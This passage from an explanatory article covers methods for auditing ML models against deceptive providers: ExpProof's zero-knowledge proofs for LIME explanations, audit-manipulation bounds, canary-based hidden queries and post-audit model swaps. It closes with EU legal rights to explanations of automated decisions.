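1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the provider from changing them later.
2. A customer submits her data and a random number. The provider combines this number with one of its own, to which it has also committed, and uses the result to generate LIME's altered inputs. Neither side can choose these inputs to suit itself.
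3. The provider returns the prediction, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof convinces the customer that both came from the committed model, without revealing the weights.

Proofs of this kind are slow to produce, so the protocol checks only that the provider's solution to LIME's regression is close to the best possible one. This takes less work than repeating the regression inside the proof.

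The provider needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. These times are for very small networks with two layers of 16 neurons and for 300 altered inputs per explanation. The experiments do not show whether the approach is practical for image networks with millions of weights.

A known weakness of LIME is that it gets little information when all the altered inputs fall in the same class. To address this, *ExpProof* also includes a variant that first searches for a nearby point where the decision changes and explains the model there. A proof takes 4.85 minutes with this variant, up from 1.17.

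If every customer receives a proof tied to the same public commitment, the provider can no longer show auditors one model and use another for customers. But a model like the one Slack and colleagues built would still pass every check, because the provider would commit to the whole model, including its detector. Preventing this would require a proof of how the provider trained the model, which *ExpProof* leaves to other work.

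### Auditing decisions instead of explanations

An auditor doesn't need an explanation to test whether a model uses gender. She can submit two applications that differ only in gender and compare the decisions. For the lender who hid gender behind taxes, changing the gender moves the score by 1.8 and reverses the decision, whatever the gradient map looks like.

She can also compare the approval rates of men and women, as most recent research on manipulated audits does, but this doesn't show whether the model uses gender. A model can use gender and still approve both groups equally often, or ignore gender and still produce a large gap if men and women have different incomes.

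Neither test requires a faithful or honestly computed map, but both require the provider to give the auditor the same answers it gives its customers, and providers have an incentive not to. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found.

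It takes very little to manipulate such an audit. If a model has a gap $d$ and the auditor tolerates a gap of $\varepsilon$, the provider must change at least

$$(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$$

answers, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the audit. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, two changed answers can hide an excess of one percentage point.

**Private knowledge.** *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) gives the auditor a set of cases whose correct answers she knows. A provider that changes answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes on these cases. If the error rate is higher than expected from a good model, she suspects manipulation.

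The method fails if the provider knows what the auditor knows, because it can then choose answers that are both fair and accurate enough to pass. It also fails if the correct answers in the auditor's data show no gap between the groups, because the provider can make the model look fair without moving it away from those answers.

In experiments with photographs of celebrities and employment records from Minnesota, providers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then set a detection threshold based on the most accurate model they could train, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 queries. The gap a provider could hide fell to zero in only one of the four cases shown, smile detection. A good model makes few mistakes on this easy task, so extra ones are easy to notice. When even unmanipulated models are often wrong, the auditor cannot distinguish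 manipulation from ordinary error.

**Hidden queries.** Godinot and colleagues make the provider answer a large set of cases, but the auditor uses only some of the answers. She retrieves these with private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets her read entries in a database without revealing which ones. The provider therefore cannot limit its changes to the cases she uses.

To catch changed answers, the auditor includes $k$ canaries, cases for which she already knows the model's real answer. If the provider changes $m$ of $n$ answers and fails to recognise a canary with probability $q$, she detects the manipulation with probability

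$$1-\Big(1-\frac{qm}{n}\Big)^k$$

Hiding the queries roughly doubled the estimated probability of detection in many of the experiments. The probability rose from 68% to 90% for race in the COMPAS data with 50 canaries, but reached only 2.8% for a dataset in which the smaller group made up 8% of the cases.

The doubling depends on an assumption about how much of its gap the provider removes. In the ordinary audit, the provider removes half, which is just enough to pass. In the hidden audit, it does not know which cases count, so it needs a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues derive this margin from a bound that guarantees a high chance of passing. In all seven of their settings, the required margin is larger than the tolerated gap, so they assume that the provider removes its whole gap. This doubles the share of changed answers, which accounts for the higher detection rate. However, the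 bound shows what is sufficient to pass, not what is necessary, so a provider could risk changing fewer answers, and the hidden audit's real advantage may be smaller.

**Changes after the audit.** A provider can also answer truthfully and replace its model later. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this can do if the new model has to agree with the old one only on the audited cases. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap: rejected members of the favoured group and approved members of the other. If the auditor checks $B$ cases and the larger group has $s_{\max}$ members, the company can always increase the gap by at least

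$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. It could widen the gap in approval rates by approving the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 400 approved women, so $N=900$. Even if the auditor picks the 300 most useful cases, the lender can still change the other 600, which widens the gap by 60 percentage points, from 10 to 70.

This worst case assumes a company that can implement any model and does not care about accuracy. The logistic regression models and neural networks that Verma and colleagues tested allowed smaller increases. A commitment like the one in *ExpProof* would close this route altogether, provided customers keep demanding proofs after the audit.

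**Selected samples.** In some audits, the company supplies the data the auditor uses to measure fairness. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company can sometimes assemble a sample that looks both fair and representative even though its full data show clear discrimination. Using larger samples and combining several statistical tests makes this much harder. The paper recommends that auditors not let the company choose the sample freely and that they keep the right to see the full dataset.

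### Legal duties to explain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues saw a loophole in the law because it did not define a valid explanation. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in February 2025, when it ruled that Dun & Bradstreet Austria must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data in an automated credit check. An explanation taken from a substitute model would not meet this standard. A rejected customer can hardly check for herself whether an explanation meets it. But a company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to an authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

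Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. If a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide it. A bank that bought its model may therefore have to explain decisions based on a network whose weights it has never seen.

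Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems; those for credit scoring would apply from December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 does not prescribe an explanation method or require proof that the explanation comes from the model that made the decision.
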